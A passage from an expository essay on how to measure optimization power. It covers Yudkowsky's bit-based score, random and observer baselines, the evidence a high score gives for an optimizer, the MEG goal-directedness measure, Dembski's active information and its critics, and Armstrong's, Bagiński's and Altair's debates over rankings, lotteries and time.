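The commenter liked this because it separates the quality of an agent's choices from its physical means. A paralysed person's arm won't rise whatever signals the brain sends, so the random baseline leaves out that outcome too. Another reader observed that this works only if the damage is in the nerves or muscles. If it is in the brain, the baseline still includes signals that would raise the arm, and the person scores worse for the same disability. The level at which actions are described also matters. Somebody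 pointed out in a later discussion that a child who struggles to pick up an object would do far better than an adult who had to choose each joint angle or muscle force separately.

Altair didn't think random output was the right comparison. Many optimization processes, such as car factories, have no clear list of possible outputs, and even where there is one, giving each output equal weight needs a justification. He also thought random outputs were too destructive to count as the status quo, because a car with random outputs jerks around and hits things, while a car with no capability sits still.

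The commenter disagreed about the car. He thought a car directed with zero intelligence is one whose controls somebody is fiddling with blindly, not one sitting still. He added that most random output is harmless. For example, an AI that types random characters at a terminal produces gibberish, which changes almost nothing. He argued that random output does great damage only when it controls something like a bulldozer, which earlier optimization has already made physically powerful. Altair maintained that it is generally easier to cause harm than to improve things, and that more powerful machinery does more damage.

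Suppose we rank arriving at the destination above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing. If nobody controls the car, it stays parked 1,023 times in 1,024, and the other time somebody happens to drive it to the destination. If the controls are random, it crashes 1,008 times in 1,024, ends up undamaged in the wrong place 15 times, which we can rank equal to staying parked, and arrives once. Arriving then scores 10 bits against either baseline, while leaving the car parked scores 0 bits against inaction and 6 bits against random control. The doctor who decides not to operate would also score higher against random treatment than against no treatment. So Altair and the commenter disagree about whether avoiding damage should count as an achievement. It probably should if we are measuring how well an agent chose among its options, but probably not if we are measuring how much the agent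 improved on what would have happened anyway.

For natural selection, the commenter suggested comparing an evolved genome with a random strand of DNA. He also suggested a more practical comparison, between the actual population and hypothetical populations that kept a random subset of the mutations that occurred over some period, instead of the ones selection preserved. This requires a model of how each hypothetical population would have fared, but it shows that a random baseline doesn't always need an agent with an output channel.

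### An observer's expectations

*Measuring Optimization Power* also describes the score as how surprised you would be by the event if there were no optimization processes around. This reading applies widely because people have at least rough expectations about most things, including forest fires. It works best when the observer didn't know about the optimizer. In Altair's example, someone climbs a hill expecting to see natural forest and finds a grid of suburban houses. The walker's beliefs from just before seeing the houses can serve as the default distribution without adjustment.

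However, different observers expect different things. Yudkowsky notes that people usually give little credit for "obvious" solutions, even ones that a chimpanzee or a snail would find very hard. People find such solutions without noticeable effort, so an equally good result doesn't seem improbable to them. He thought this was one reason many people said in 2008 that AI had made no progress. They compared programs with what any human could do, although the programs did far better than a random noise generator.

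A human baseline can be a deliberate choice. When Altair wonders how competent a friend is, he imagines what a typical person would do in the same situation. If one typical person in 32 would do as well as the friend, the friend scores 5 bits. This is a good measurement, but it can't be compared with a score that uses random noise as the baseline.

A different problem is that an outcome may not be improbable to a very well-informed observer. *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* imagines a weather expert who knew three days ago that there would be a storm, and a superintelligence for whom the storm was certain. The same post considers treating optimization as pushing the world into improbable states. Many people would call Elon Musk a powerful optimizer on those grounds, but a good enough predictor wouldn't have been surprised when Tesla and SpaceX succeeded.

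Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, pointed out that leaving the optimizer out of the calculation, the natural approach, is harder than it sounds. He used Yudkowsky's story of being driven to the airport by a friend. The baseline might be a driver who turns at random at every intersection. If there are 20 intersections with three choices at each, and only one sequence of turns leads to the airport, arriving scores about 32 bits.

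But Yudkowsky expects to arrive on time whichever turns the friend takes, so that baseline doesn't match what he believes. To construct it, he has to forget that the friend is pursuing a goal while keeping his other beliefs fixed, including those about the streets and the car. People can often do this, but Demski suspected that a general written procedure for it would need some kind of "agency detector", since one has to identify the agent before one can selectively forget it. He therefore regarded the score as a check on agents that one has already located, not as a method for locating them.

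Altair answered that this kind of deletion didn't seem so strange to him, because people do it all the time and get meaningful results. He also proposed an alternative, which is to consider every path the whole system could take, work out how far each climbs the preference ordering, and compare the actual path with the average. The average includes the optimizer's path, but the other paths outweigh it unless most of them climb just as far. This method avoids the agency detector, but it still needs a weight for each path, so one must still decide how likely each path is. Altair accepted this, because he thinks optimization is meaningful only relative to some other expectation.

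### A fact about the world or about the observer?

Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued at length in 2023 about the role of expectations. One of them, Garrett Baker, was skeptical of any measure that depends on a prior. Such a measure seemed to him to imply that learning how an agent works makes its results objectively less optimized, and that an algorithm stops being an optimizer for the person who wrote it and knows where it will end up.

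Altair replied that the prior describes a world without the optimizer, so someone who knows all about the optimizer can still work out how surprising the result would have been without it. Baker compared this to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, and doubted that anyone could build an atomic theory that way. Altair answered that a measure is different from a definition. Length measures how much of an object there is, but we don't define an object as "a thing that has length". He defined optimization as the movement of a system's state up an ordering, and Yudkowsky's score measures how much of this has happened.

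Another commenter thought the analogy failed because length is a feature of the world, while Yudkowsky's score seems to belong to somebody's picture of the world. The same puzzle comes up in thermodynamics. If entropy reflects our uncertainty about a system, then it seems that ice cubes melt because we become less certain of their state. Altair hoped to replace the probabilities with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of something. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whoever is looking. He was trying to show that a system is being objectively optimized when its complexity falls, but said he was still working through the mathematics. As it stands, the idea leaves out the preference ordering, so freezing water would count as optimization whether or not anybody wanted it frozen.

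One of the post's authors answered Baker with the example of a robot that tidies a room, where the room can only be tidy or untidy. The author is extremely confident that the room would be untidy without the robot, and gives only a 1/2048 chance that it would be tidy. When the robot tidies it, the robot scores 11 bits. Studying how the robot works doesn't reduce this score, because the score doesn't come from uncertainty about the robot. Greater confidence that the room would otherwise be untidy increases the score. If the chance of its being tidy were one in a million, the same robot would score about 20 bits.

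The commenter who had raised the map and the territory still objected that somebody with complete information would know that the robot cleans the room, and would have no reason to consider a world in which it doesn't. On this view, the alternatives disappear as knowledge grows, and the optimization seems to disappear with them. The author replied that the comparison is with a fixed baseline, and that new information about the actual world can show that it is further from that baseline as easily as closer. Anyone who distrusts talk of worlds that never happened can run a controlled experiment, recording what happens in a messy room with the robot and then in a room set up the same way without it.

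This is the best answer in the thread, because different people can run the experiment and get the same result. But measuring a default probability of 1/2048 takes thousands of runs without the robot. If we do 100 runs and the room stays untidy in all of them, we can be 95% confident only that the robot's score is at least about 5 bits.

The experiment also depends on how the experimenter defines "the same way". If every atom started in the same place and physics were deterministic, every run without the robot would end identically. The tail mass would then be either 0 or 1, and the robot's score would be infinite or zero. An observer who knew exactly what would happen without the robot would also assign a tail mass of 0 or 1. A score of 11 bits requires something to vary between runs, such as who walks past the room and whether they feel like tidying it. The experimenter decides how much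 variation to allow, and that decision can change the score. But if experimenters record their decision, others can repeat the experiment, so the score is as objective as most experimental results. Evolution on Earth, however, has run only once, and nobody can rerun it without natural selection, so its default probabilities have to come from a model.

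## Does a high score show that something was optimizing?

Yudkowsky thought it does. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he wrote that the score "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", because highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes that produce them. Without an optimizer, a 20-bit result happens about once in a million tries, so when we see such a result, an optimizer seems the more likely explanation. This inference can go wrong if the observer chose the ranking after seeing the result, or if the score is the wrong probability to use as evidence.

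### Goals chosen after the fact

Suppose we flip a fair coin 30 times and get a random-looking sequence. It is one of 2^30 possible sequences, about a billion, so it scores 30 bits if we rank it first, as a mind that wanted exactly this sequence would. Any other sequence would also score 30 bits under a ranking that put it first, so the score is not evidence of optimization if we can choose the ranking after seeing the result. Hanson raised the general form of this problem under *Optimization*, where he worried that any behaviour could be explained as the pursuit of something.

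Yudkowsky raised this question with the same 30 coin flips and answered it using minimum message length, a version of Occam's razor in which the best explanation gives the shortest total message. The message includes both the explanation and any details the explanation leaves out. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is makes the message longer, so supposing a mind is worthwhile only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than it adds.

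Suppose it takes 10 bits to say that a mind controls the coin. If the coin lands heads on all 30 flips, perhaps another 5 bits are enough to say that the mind wants heads and always gets it. That message takes 15 bits, while listing the flips one by one takes 30. If the flips look random, the only way to say what the mind wants is to list all 30, so a message that includes the mind takes at least 40 bits, which is longer than the list alone. The 10 and the 5 are invented, and the real lengths depend on the language of the message, but few languages have a short name for any particular random-looking string.

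Comparing probabilities leads to the same answer. A mind that is equally likely to want any of the 2^30 strings, and always gets what it wants, produces each string with probability 2^−30. A fair coin does too, so the string is not evidence for either. If a stranger instead wrote down a random-looking string, then flipped the coin 30 times and got exactly that string, we would know the goal in advance, and the result would favour a trick over luck by about a billion to one.

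We usually aren't told what goal a suspected optimizer has. In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed out that most things we usefully call optimizers have preferences that last from one observation to the next, and that things of the same kind, such as humans, often have similar preferences. We can therefore infer a goal from some of the evidence and use it to predict the rest. He uses the term "epistemic profit" for the gain in predictive accuracy minus a penalty for supposing a mind and working out its preferences and power.

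For example, suppose we repeatedly offer an unfamiliar agent two of the eight outcomes X0 to X7 and record which it chooses. Listing its choices takes 1 bit each. There are 8! = 40,320 possible rankings without ties, so specifying one takes 15.3 bits, or 25.3 with the 10 bits for the mind. If the agent always chooses the outcome it ranks higher, specifying the mind and its ranking takes fewer bits than listing the choices once there are at least 26 of them.

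We could instead write a table of which outcome the agent chooses from each of the 28 possible pairs, without assuming that it has preferences. The table takes 28 bits, so the ranking has only a narrow advantage. With twenty outcomes, the ranking takes 61 bits and the table 190, so the case that the agent has preferences is much stronger. An agent with circular preferences has no ranking, so we would need the table.

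Stating the goal rarely shortens the description of a single result. Yudkowsky concedes in the comments that for just one problem, "This is the goal" may not make the message much shorter than "This is the output."

### When a mechanical description is enough

Thirty heads in a row pass the message-length test, but they don't show that a mind is at work. "The coin always comes up heads" predicts the flips just as well as "the coin always wants to come up heads", without the 10 bits it takes to describe a mind. Yudkowsky therefore adds a condition for taking the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. There must be no better description that leaves out optimization.

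According to Yudkowsky, optimization is the better explanation when we can disturb a system enough that we can't predict its steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. If road closures force the driver in the airport example onto a different route each day, listing the turns at 20 three-way intersections for five days takes about 158 bits. Someone with a map and a list of closures can predict most of those turns from the goal "get to the airport quickly". That goal takes only a few bits to state and can also be used to predict the sixth day's turns.

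One commenter asked whether the principle of least action is infinitely intelligent. In its simplest form, under this physical principle, a moving object takes the path that minimizes a quantity called the action. The commenter couldn't work out the exact paths of several objects pulling on one another, but found that the actual paths always had less action than any alternative they could think of. If we rank paths by their action, the actual path can get an enormous score. But Newton's laws determine the same path moment by moment, without reference to a goal, so Yudkowsky's condition rules out the intentional stance here.

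The condition depends on who is observing. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind far more powerful than ours might not need to think of people as having goals, because it could predict our brains the way we predict machinery. It would be strange to conclude from this that humans don't optimize. Another commenter called a program that plays provably perfect checkers the most powerful possible optimizer for that game, and thought its being deterministic was irrelevant. That seems right if we define optimization by results. The condition is better understood as a rule for when an observer should explain something by its goals, and a process that fails it may still be steering towards an outcome.

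### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formal measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

A goal alone doesn't determine a prediction, since an agent can pursue it well or badly. For each level of expected utility that the agent could achieve, the method therefore finds the most random policy that achieves it. A policy gives the probability of each choice in each situation, and "most random" means having the highest entropy, so that the policy assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of success. The method then selects whichever of these policies best predicts what the agent actually does. For a single decision:

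MEG = average of log₂(probability the selected policy gives to the agent's choice) + log₂(number of options)

The second term subtracts the accuracy of a random guess. With several decisions, one adds up the terms for each.

For a single decision, the most random policies make the probability of each option proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The number β represents how reliably the agent pursues the goal. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes increasingly certain to take the best option.

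In the paper's example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has β = ln 2, which also gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and get a MEG of 0.19 (0.28 bits) for this mouse and 0.69 (1 bit) for one that always goes towards the cheese.

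A mouse that moves at random has a MEG of 0, but its expected optimization score is 0.5 bits, because it gets the cheese half the time and each success scores 1 bit. The 80% mouse has an expected score of 0.8 bits. Luck therefore raises the expected optimization score but not MEG. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that behaviour provides for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Over 30 independent trials, the 80% mouse provides about 8 bits of evidence on average, and the perfect mouse provides 30.

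A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a MEG of 1 bit, although its optimization score is 0. Its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The paper mentions the option of giving agents that do worse than random a negative sign, but keeps the unsigned version for simplicity.

In one of the paper's experiments, an agent crosses a 4 by 10 grid to reach a goal in the far corner. There is a cliff along the top row, and wind sometimes blows the agent towards it. The goal covers one square at first, then two, three and four. MEG for the true goal fell as the task became easier, because more policies do well on an easy task and success is therefore weaker evidence of trying. The optimization score also falls, since a larger target makes an outcome at least as good more probable.

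MEG stayed high when the researchers had the method search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour instead of specifying the goal themselves. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like an agent whose goal was to reach only those squares. An observer who infers a goal from behaviour can therefore infer a narrower goal than the real one, which makes the same behaviour look more strongly directed.

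Searching for a goal also brings back the problem of the 30 coin flips. If the goal can be any function of the agent's own actions, every deterministic agent has the maximum MEG, because some function rewards exactly what it does. The paper says that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs therefore wouldn't be very insightful. The method avoids the problem by allowing only goals about other things, such as the agent's position on the grid. The paper also mentions penalizing complex utility functions, which is close to Yudkowsky's message-length test.

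However, MEG compares the goal only with random choice, not with a mechanical explanation. If heads wins a game, a coin that always lands heads gets the maximum score of 1 bit per toss. MacDermott and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Orseau and others (2018), who calculate the probability that a system is a goal-directed "agent" and not "just a device". That is closer to Yudkowsky's condition, although the answer depends on which devices one considers.

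A low MEG isn't good evidence that a system has no goal, because the system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. MEG also depends on the situations in which the system is observed. Two almost identical policies can have very different MEG values if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment.

### The p-value objection

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If "extreme" means "highly preferred", this is the tail mass, so the optimization score is the negative base-2 logarithm of a one-sided p-value. The conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance corresponds to a score of 4.3 bits.

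A commenter on the 2008 post thought that Yudkowsky's claim about evidence suffered from the same fallacy as p-values. To decide whether there was an optimizer, we need the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what actually happened if there was an optimizer, divided by its probability if there wasn't. The score instead uses the probability of getting an outcome at least this good without an optimizer. That probability includes better outcomes that didn't happen, and doesn't depend on what an optimizer would have done. In the commenter's example, we know in advance that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer, even though a result at least that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

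The same thing can happen with eight outcomes. Suppose an optimizer would bring about X7 90% of the time and each of the others 1 time in 70. The actual outcome, X6, scores 2 bits. Without an optimizer, X6 has a probability of 1/8, so observing X6 favours the absence of an optimizer by 8.75 to 1. If we had learned only that the outcome was at least as good as X6, the evidence would have favoured an optimizer by about 3.7 to 1 (0.914 ÷ 0.25). The score is based on this vaguer information, which leaves out the fact that the outcome wasn't X7.

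The commenter noted that Yudkowsky's claim holds if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Suppose outcomes vary continuously and an optimizer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 bits. A result of b bits then gives a likelihood ratio of 2^b ÷ 69.3 in favour of an optimizer. Each extra bit doubles the ratio, as Yudkowsky's claim suggests, but the evidence favours an optimizer only above about 6 bits. The ratio is about 15 to 1 at 10 bits and about 15,000 to 1 at 20 bits.

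We still have to multiply these ratios by the prior odds that an optimizer was present. If those odds were a million to one against, a ratio of 15,000 to 1 in favor leaves them at about 67 to 1 against.

### The best of N options

A commenter in a 2012 discussion started by Armstrong suggested the more specific hypothesis that an optimizer generates N options at random and picks the best. We can then compare how well different values of N explain the option it picked.

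Let F be the fraction of options, weighted by the default distribution, that are worse than the one chosen. If options vary continuously, then:

likelihood of N = N × F^(N−1)

Any of the N options could be the best one, which gives the factor N, and the other N − 1 must all be worse, which gives F^(N−1). If N is 1, there was no selection and the likelihood is 1. A b-bit result has F = 1 − 2^−b, and the likelihood is then highest when N is about 2^b. Among whole numbers, 2^b − 1 and 2^b tie exactly if 2^b is itself a whole number. For a 10-bit result, F is 1023/1024:

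| N | Likelihood compared with no selection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 91 |
| 1,024 | 377 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | about 4 × 10^−38 |

This answers the objection about 100-bit optimizers. An optimizer that picks the best of 2^100 options would almost never score as low as 10 bits. A 10-bit score is therefore overwhelming evidence against the presence of such an optimizer, though it supports the hypothesis that an optimizer picked the best of about a thousand options.

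Even the best-fitting value of N makes the result only 377 times as likely as chance does, not 1,024 times as the score might suggest. That ratio is about 8.56 bits, 1.44 less than the score. The difference is close to 1.44 bits for any high score, and 1.44 bits is also the average score of a random draw from a continuous range. The ratio of 377 still overstates the evidence, because we chose N to fit the result. A fair test would average the likelihood over the values of N that seemed plausible beforehand.

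When there are only a few possible outcomes, each covers a range of F, and the likelihood has to be added up over that range. In the eight-outcome example, the best of N random options is X6 with probability (7/8)^N − (6/8)^N. This is highest at N = 5, where it is about 2.2 times the probability without selection. For X7, the best possible outcome, the probability is 1 − (7/8)^N, which keeps rising with N. Getting X7 therefore shows that N is probably not small, but doesn't help distinguish a strong optimizer from an even stronger one.

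The commenter also suggested replacing N with a number that controls how strongly the choice favours options with higher expected utility. In its simplest form, this is the model of behaviour that MacDermott and colleagues later used for the mouse, where β plays the same role. The commenter thought most people wouldn't want to use these methods because likelihoods are hard to calculate and communicate. One could report only the best estimate of N and its precision.

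A large N shows that there was selection, but not who did it. Suppose 1,000 fund managers pick their investments at random, and a magazine profiles the most successful one. That manager's results will typically score about 10 bits. The N with the highest likelihood will be about 1,000, which is correct, but it reflects the magazine's choice among lucky and unlucky managers rather than any selection by the manager.

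### Active information

One reader joked in 2008 that the score gave supporters of intelligent design the new principle that a universe highly optimized for life implies an optimizing agent. Intelligent design is the view that living things show evidence of a designer, and its supporters already used similar arithmetic. William Dembski, one of the movement's most influential writers, had introduced several measures based on logarithms of probabilities. *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"* (Tellgren, 2007) gives as an example the probability that a pattern would arise without the foresight and guidance of an intelligent agent.

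Dembski and Robert Marks later used a measure called active information. If a baseline search finds some target with probability p, and the search being studied finds it with probability q, then:

active information = log₂( q ÷ p )

Suppose the target is "at least as good as X6" and the baseline is the default distribution, so p is 1/4. A search that always succeeds has 2 bits of active information, the same as X6's optimization score. A search that succeeds 80% of the time has 1.68 bits.

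*A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) applies the idea to the biologist Richard Dawkins's Weasel program, which evolves random letters into a line from Shakespeare. Typing letters at random would take about 10^40 tries, while one version of the program takes about 728. The logarithm of the ratio is about 124 bits.

Searches with a lot of active information are rare. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) uses a version of the measure based on average performance and shows that at most a fraction 2^−b of possible search strategies have b bits or more. A similar theorem by Dembski, Winston Ewert and Marks states that if we draw a search at random from all possible searches, the chance that it succeeds with probability q or more is at most p ÷ q. They conclude that whatever chose a successful search must have built the information into it. Felsenstein and English (2015),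 in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, read them as implying that a designer chose it.

Felsenstein and English don't dispute the details of the mathematics, but they object that evolution is nothing like a search drawn at random from this collection, which includes searches that ignore fitness and even some that favour less fit organisms. In their example, a simple organism has 1,000 DNA bases, so 3,000 other sequences differ from it by one base. At each step, the fittest of these replaces the current sequence if it is fitter. After one step from a random sequence, the organism is about 3,001 times as likely to have the fittest sequence of all as it was at the start. That is 11.6 bits of active information, and it requires only that sequences differ in fitness and that fitter ones replace less fit ones.

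English also simulated the worst kind of case, in which a sequence's fitness is unrelated to that of its neighbours. The organism still typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all sequences, which is an optimization score of more than 12 bits. Real organisms can reach fitter sequences more easily, because the ordinary laws of physics tend to give similar sequences similar fitness. We should therefore expect natural selection to produce a large amount of active information without a designer.

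The optimization score is high in these cases too, but Yudkowsky counts natural selection as an optimization process. A well-adapted organism is evidence for optimization in his sense, and natural selection is enough to explain it. Dembski's argument needs the further claim that a designer explains the result better than natural selection. Active information can't establish this because it compares a search only with the baseline. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (2009) similarly criticizes his earlier method for detecting design, because it rules out natural laws before chance and so never compares natural laws and design on equal terms.

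## Is a ranking enough when results are uncertain?

An even chance of X4 or X7 has an expected score of 2 bits, the same as getting X6 for certain. In 2012, Armstrong concluded that no rule could turn the scores of separate outcomes into a sensible score for a gamble between them.

Yudkowsky had compared his measure to entropy, so Armstrong first tried the rule for entropy, which averages over the possible states and adds the uncertainty about which one is actual. The average here is 2 bits and the coin flip adds 1, for a total of 3. But getting X7 for certain also scores 3 bits, and an even chance of X7 or something worse can't be as good as that, so uncertainty about the result shouldn't raise the score.

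Leaving out the extra bit gives the gamble a score of 2 bits, the same as X6, which looks more reasonable with the original utilities. But if X7 is worth ten trillion instead of 7, the gamble is worth about five trillion on average, far more than X6. If the utility of X6 then rises to ten trillion minus 1, X6 is far better than the gamble. Both still score 2 bits in all three cases because the order of the eight outcomes stays the same.

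Armstrong considered a possible way out, which is to rank the lotteries themselves. Imagine a list of every lottery over the eight outcomes, ordered by expected utility, with the default weight spread evenly over all the ways of dividing up the probability. The tail mass of a lottery is then the share of the list that is at least as good. For his three sets of utilities, this gives:

| Utilities | Expected utility of the gamble | Expected utility of X6 | Gamble's score among lotteries | X6's score among lotteries |
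|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 5.5 | 6 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| X7 raised to ten trillion | about 5 trillion | 6 | 7.0 | almost 0 |
| X6 also raised, to ten trillion minus 1 | about 5 trillion | almost 10 trillion | 4.0 | 259 |

The better prospect now always gets the higher score. However, getting X7 for certain is the single best point in a continuous range, so its score is infinite. Armstrong shows how this causes trouble for averaging with a lottery that gives X7 with probability 10^−1000 and X0 otherwise. The average of its outcomes' scores is infinite, so it scores higher than X6, although nearly every lottery on the list is better. Its own position on the list gives it a score of almost 0.

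Armstrong therefore gave up averaging. He thought any lotteries the optimizer could cause must be counted as outcomes from the start. This made him uneasy, because in Bayesian thinking a lottery only expresses uncertainty about which outcome will happen and is not itself an outcome.

The even spread of weight is also hard to justify. The default distribution over X0 to X7 is itself one lottery, and we can't use it to work out how likely the others are. The random-action baseline suits this method better, since each action produces a lottery that we can weight by the chance of picking that action at random. But we still need expected utilities to rank the lotteries, so a ranking of the eight outcomes is no longer enough.

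### A bold agent and a cautious one

Mateusz Bagiński examined the ranking-only approach in 2024 at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. He gave an example without utilities. A bold agent achieves the best outcome half the time and the third best half the time. A cautious agent achieves the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best 1% of the time. Bagiński argued that we can't tell from a preference ordering which agent optimizes more.

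A ranking can settle some comparisons between lotteries. If one agent is at least as likely as another to reach every level of the ranking, and more likely to reach some level, it does better whatever the utilities are. But here the bold agent is more likely to get the best outcome (50% against 0%), while the cautious agent is more likely to get at least the second best (99% against 50%). With utilities from 0 to 7, the bold agent's expected utility is 6 and the cautious agent's is 5.98. If X6 is worth 6.9, the cautious agent's rises to 6.87, which puts it clearly ahead.

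The expected score ranks the bold agent above the cautious one. X7, X6, X5 and X4 score 3, 2, 1.42 and 1 bits, so the bold agent averages 2.21 bits and the cautious agent 1.99. But this comparison works only because the score is being used as a utility function, and the gaps between its values come from the default distribution, which doesn't depend on how much anyone wants the outcomes.

Suppose X7 and X6 each have a default probability of 1/16, X5 has 3/8, and the other five outcomes share the remaining half equally. The ranking hasn't changed, but the bold agent now averages 2.50 bits and the cautious agent 2.98. The third-best outcome is now common, so the bold agent loses more bits by ending up with it half the time.

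The score also implies an odd attitude to risk. In the original example, an even chance of X7 or X0 averages 1.5 bits, slightly more than a certain X5, although X5 is the third-best outcome and X0 is the worst. With many more possible outcomes, a guaranteed result in the top 1/1,024 scores 10 bits, about the same as a coin flip between a one-in-a-million result and the worst possible one. Patients who rank the possible results of an operation have no reason to regard that gamble as equal to the guaranteed result.

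Other formulas use the same two inputs but rank the agents differently. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested subtracting a correction from the expected score. The correction is the average score the agent's results would have if the agent's own distribution were the default. With this change, a process that changes nothing scores 0 instead of 1.09, which is an improvement. The cautious agent scores 1.98 bits and the bold agent 1.71, which reverses their earlier order.

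The correction has a serious fault of its own, because it penalizes uncertainty even when the uncertainty can only help. A certain X0 scores 0, while an even chance of X0 or X1 scores −0.40. The expected score never penalizes such uncertainty, so it is the better of the two. But how it compares Bagiński's agents still depends on an attitude to risk that the ranking doesn't provide.

### When to measure

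Bagiński found a similar gap in the treatment of time, even where nothing is left to chance. A process passes through a series of states, and a ranking of states doesn't determine a ranking of series. Suppose three processes run for four days:

| Process | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | X2 | X2 | X2 | X7 | 1.06 |
| Level | X5 | X5 | X5 | X5 | 1.42 |
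| Early | X7 | X7 | X7 | X1 | 2.30 |

Late wins if we look only at the last day, Level wins if we compare the worst days, and Early wins if we average the scores. We couldn't take an average from a ranking alone, because ranks have no sizes to add up. We could number the states 0, 1, 2 and so on from the bottom, but Bagiński thought this an unjustified hack.

Bagiński found that a ranking lets us compare the processes at a chosen point in their own records, such as the best, worst or median day. Judging by the best day favours an agent that reaches a peak once, while judging by the worst favours one that avoids setbacks. He also considered requiring that no state be worse than the one before, but that rules out anyone who accepts a temporary loss for a later gain, such as a family that tears out its kitchen to build a better one.

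If a process ends, the final state is the obvious one to measure. If it goes on forever but settles down, we can measure it after it settles, although someone has to decide what counts as settled. Bagiński also tried dividing a long process into episodes, but this leads back to the original problem, because someone has to choose where to divide the process and how to judge each episode.

With scores, we can add up the whole series, usually giving less weight to later moments. The default distribution can also change with time. If an untended garden has an even chance of being tidy after a week and a 1/1,024 chance after a year, a gardener who keeps it tidy scores 1 bit after a week and 10 after a year, even though the garden looks the same. Bagiński pointed out that anyone who seeks the highest total is simply maximizing a reward at each step, as reinforcement learning does. He doubted that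 a purely ordinal concept was much use if measuring optimization requires numerical values anyway.

Altair told Bagiński that he never combines states across time, because the quality of the later states makes the earlier ones irrelevant. If somebody values having had an experience, the memory of it is part of the later state and can affect its rank. This view is consistent and implies that Late beats Early in the table. But it requires a final moment, and some systems don't have a natural one.

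Altair now leads Dovetail, a small research group that studies the theory of agents. In *Defining optimization*, a page he wrote for the group's wiki, he considers ergodic systems, in which every path eventually spreads out over the available states. In a sense nothing can optimize such a system permanently, so he suggests that optimization can be a temporary property of a path. A measurement taken late enough would then miss it, just as one taken after the tide has washed away a sandcastle would miss the optimization that was there at noon.

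In a second *Draft*, on an "optimization toolbox", Altair proposes reserving the term "optimization power" for bits gained per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. A process that gains 2 bits in one hour then has four times the power of one that takes four hours to gain the same amount. He also suggests plotting the score over the whole path. A curve that falls before it climbs may indicate an agent, since an agent can accept worse states on the way to better ones.

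For a single ranking, "the best possible optimizer" can mean several things. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* lists four without choosing among them: reaching the top, going from the bottom to the top, doing so in the shortest time, and doing better than every other process in some class.

### Altair's defence of rankings

Altair thinks the demand for utilities confuses optimization with agency. He defines optimization as movement up an ordering, which doesn't require anybody to have preferences. His introductory *Draft* describes space probes that roll to the bottom of a crater on a foggy planet. We can rank the probes' positions by how low they are, and the probes move up that ranking without having any preferences.

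An agent is a special kind of optimizer that has to choose between actions with uncertain results. In Altair's example under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the states run from A, the worst, to E, the best, and an agent starts in C. One action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D. The other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The agent can't choose sensibly until it has decided how much better E is than D, and so on for the other states. If the five states are evenly spaced in value, the two actions tie exactly. Making E slightly more valuable would then favor the second action, while making A slightly worse would favor the first.

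Altair says that gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, doesn't face this choice because it simply moves in the direction that reduces the error. Natural selection doesn't weigh up gambles either, he says, since mutations occur at random and some of the organisms that carry them die. He doesn't rule out that someone could describe these processes as calculating an expected utility, but he has never needed that description to understand optimization. In a footnote to his introductory draft, he likewise calls the ordering "emphatically not a utility function".

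His absolute measure, which is the optimization score, fits this view well. It needs only a ranking, a default distribution and one state to evaluate. So does the relative measure, which subtracts the score of an earlier state. The toolbox draft adds a third for systems that tend to rise or fall in the ranking by themselves:

counterfactual optimization = change in score along this path − average change in score over a set of starting points

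A path from X4 to X6 gains 1 bit. If the average path gains 0.4 bits, the path's counterfactual optimization is the difference, 0.6 bits. Preventing a decline also counts. If the average path loses 3 bits because water escapes from a bottle, a capped bottle that keeps its water scores 3 bits. Bottle caps are a standard awkward case in this literature, and Altair hoped the measure would help people discuss them more precisely. A reader replied that a cap isn't an optimizer because it isn't robust and stops holding the water in when its surroundings change.

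The score depends heavily on which starting points are included. Altair suggests using all possible starting points or a sample of them. Suppose each of the eight states is a starting point and every path leads to X7. The average gain is 1.91 bits, so a path from X4 scores only 0.09 bits and a path from X6 scores −0.91. The eight scores average 0, although the system reaches the best state every time. The measure can therefore detect a reliable optimizer only if the set includes enough starting points where the optimizer is missing or broken.

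The counterfactual measure doesn't help with Bagiński's two agents. As he observed, if agents start from the same state and face the same average, subtracting that average from each expected score can't change which agent scores higher in expectation.

### What the defence leaves open

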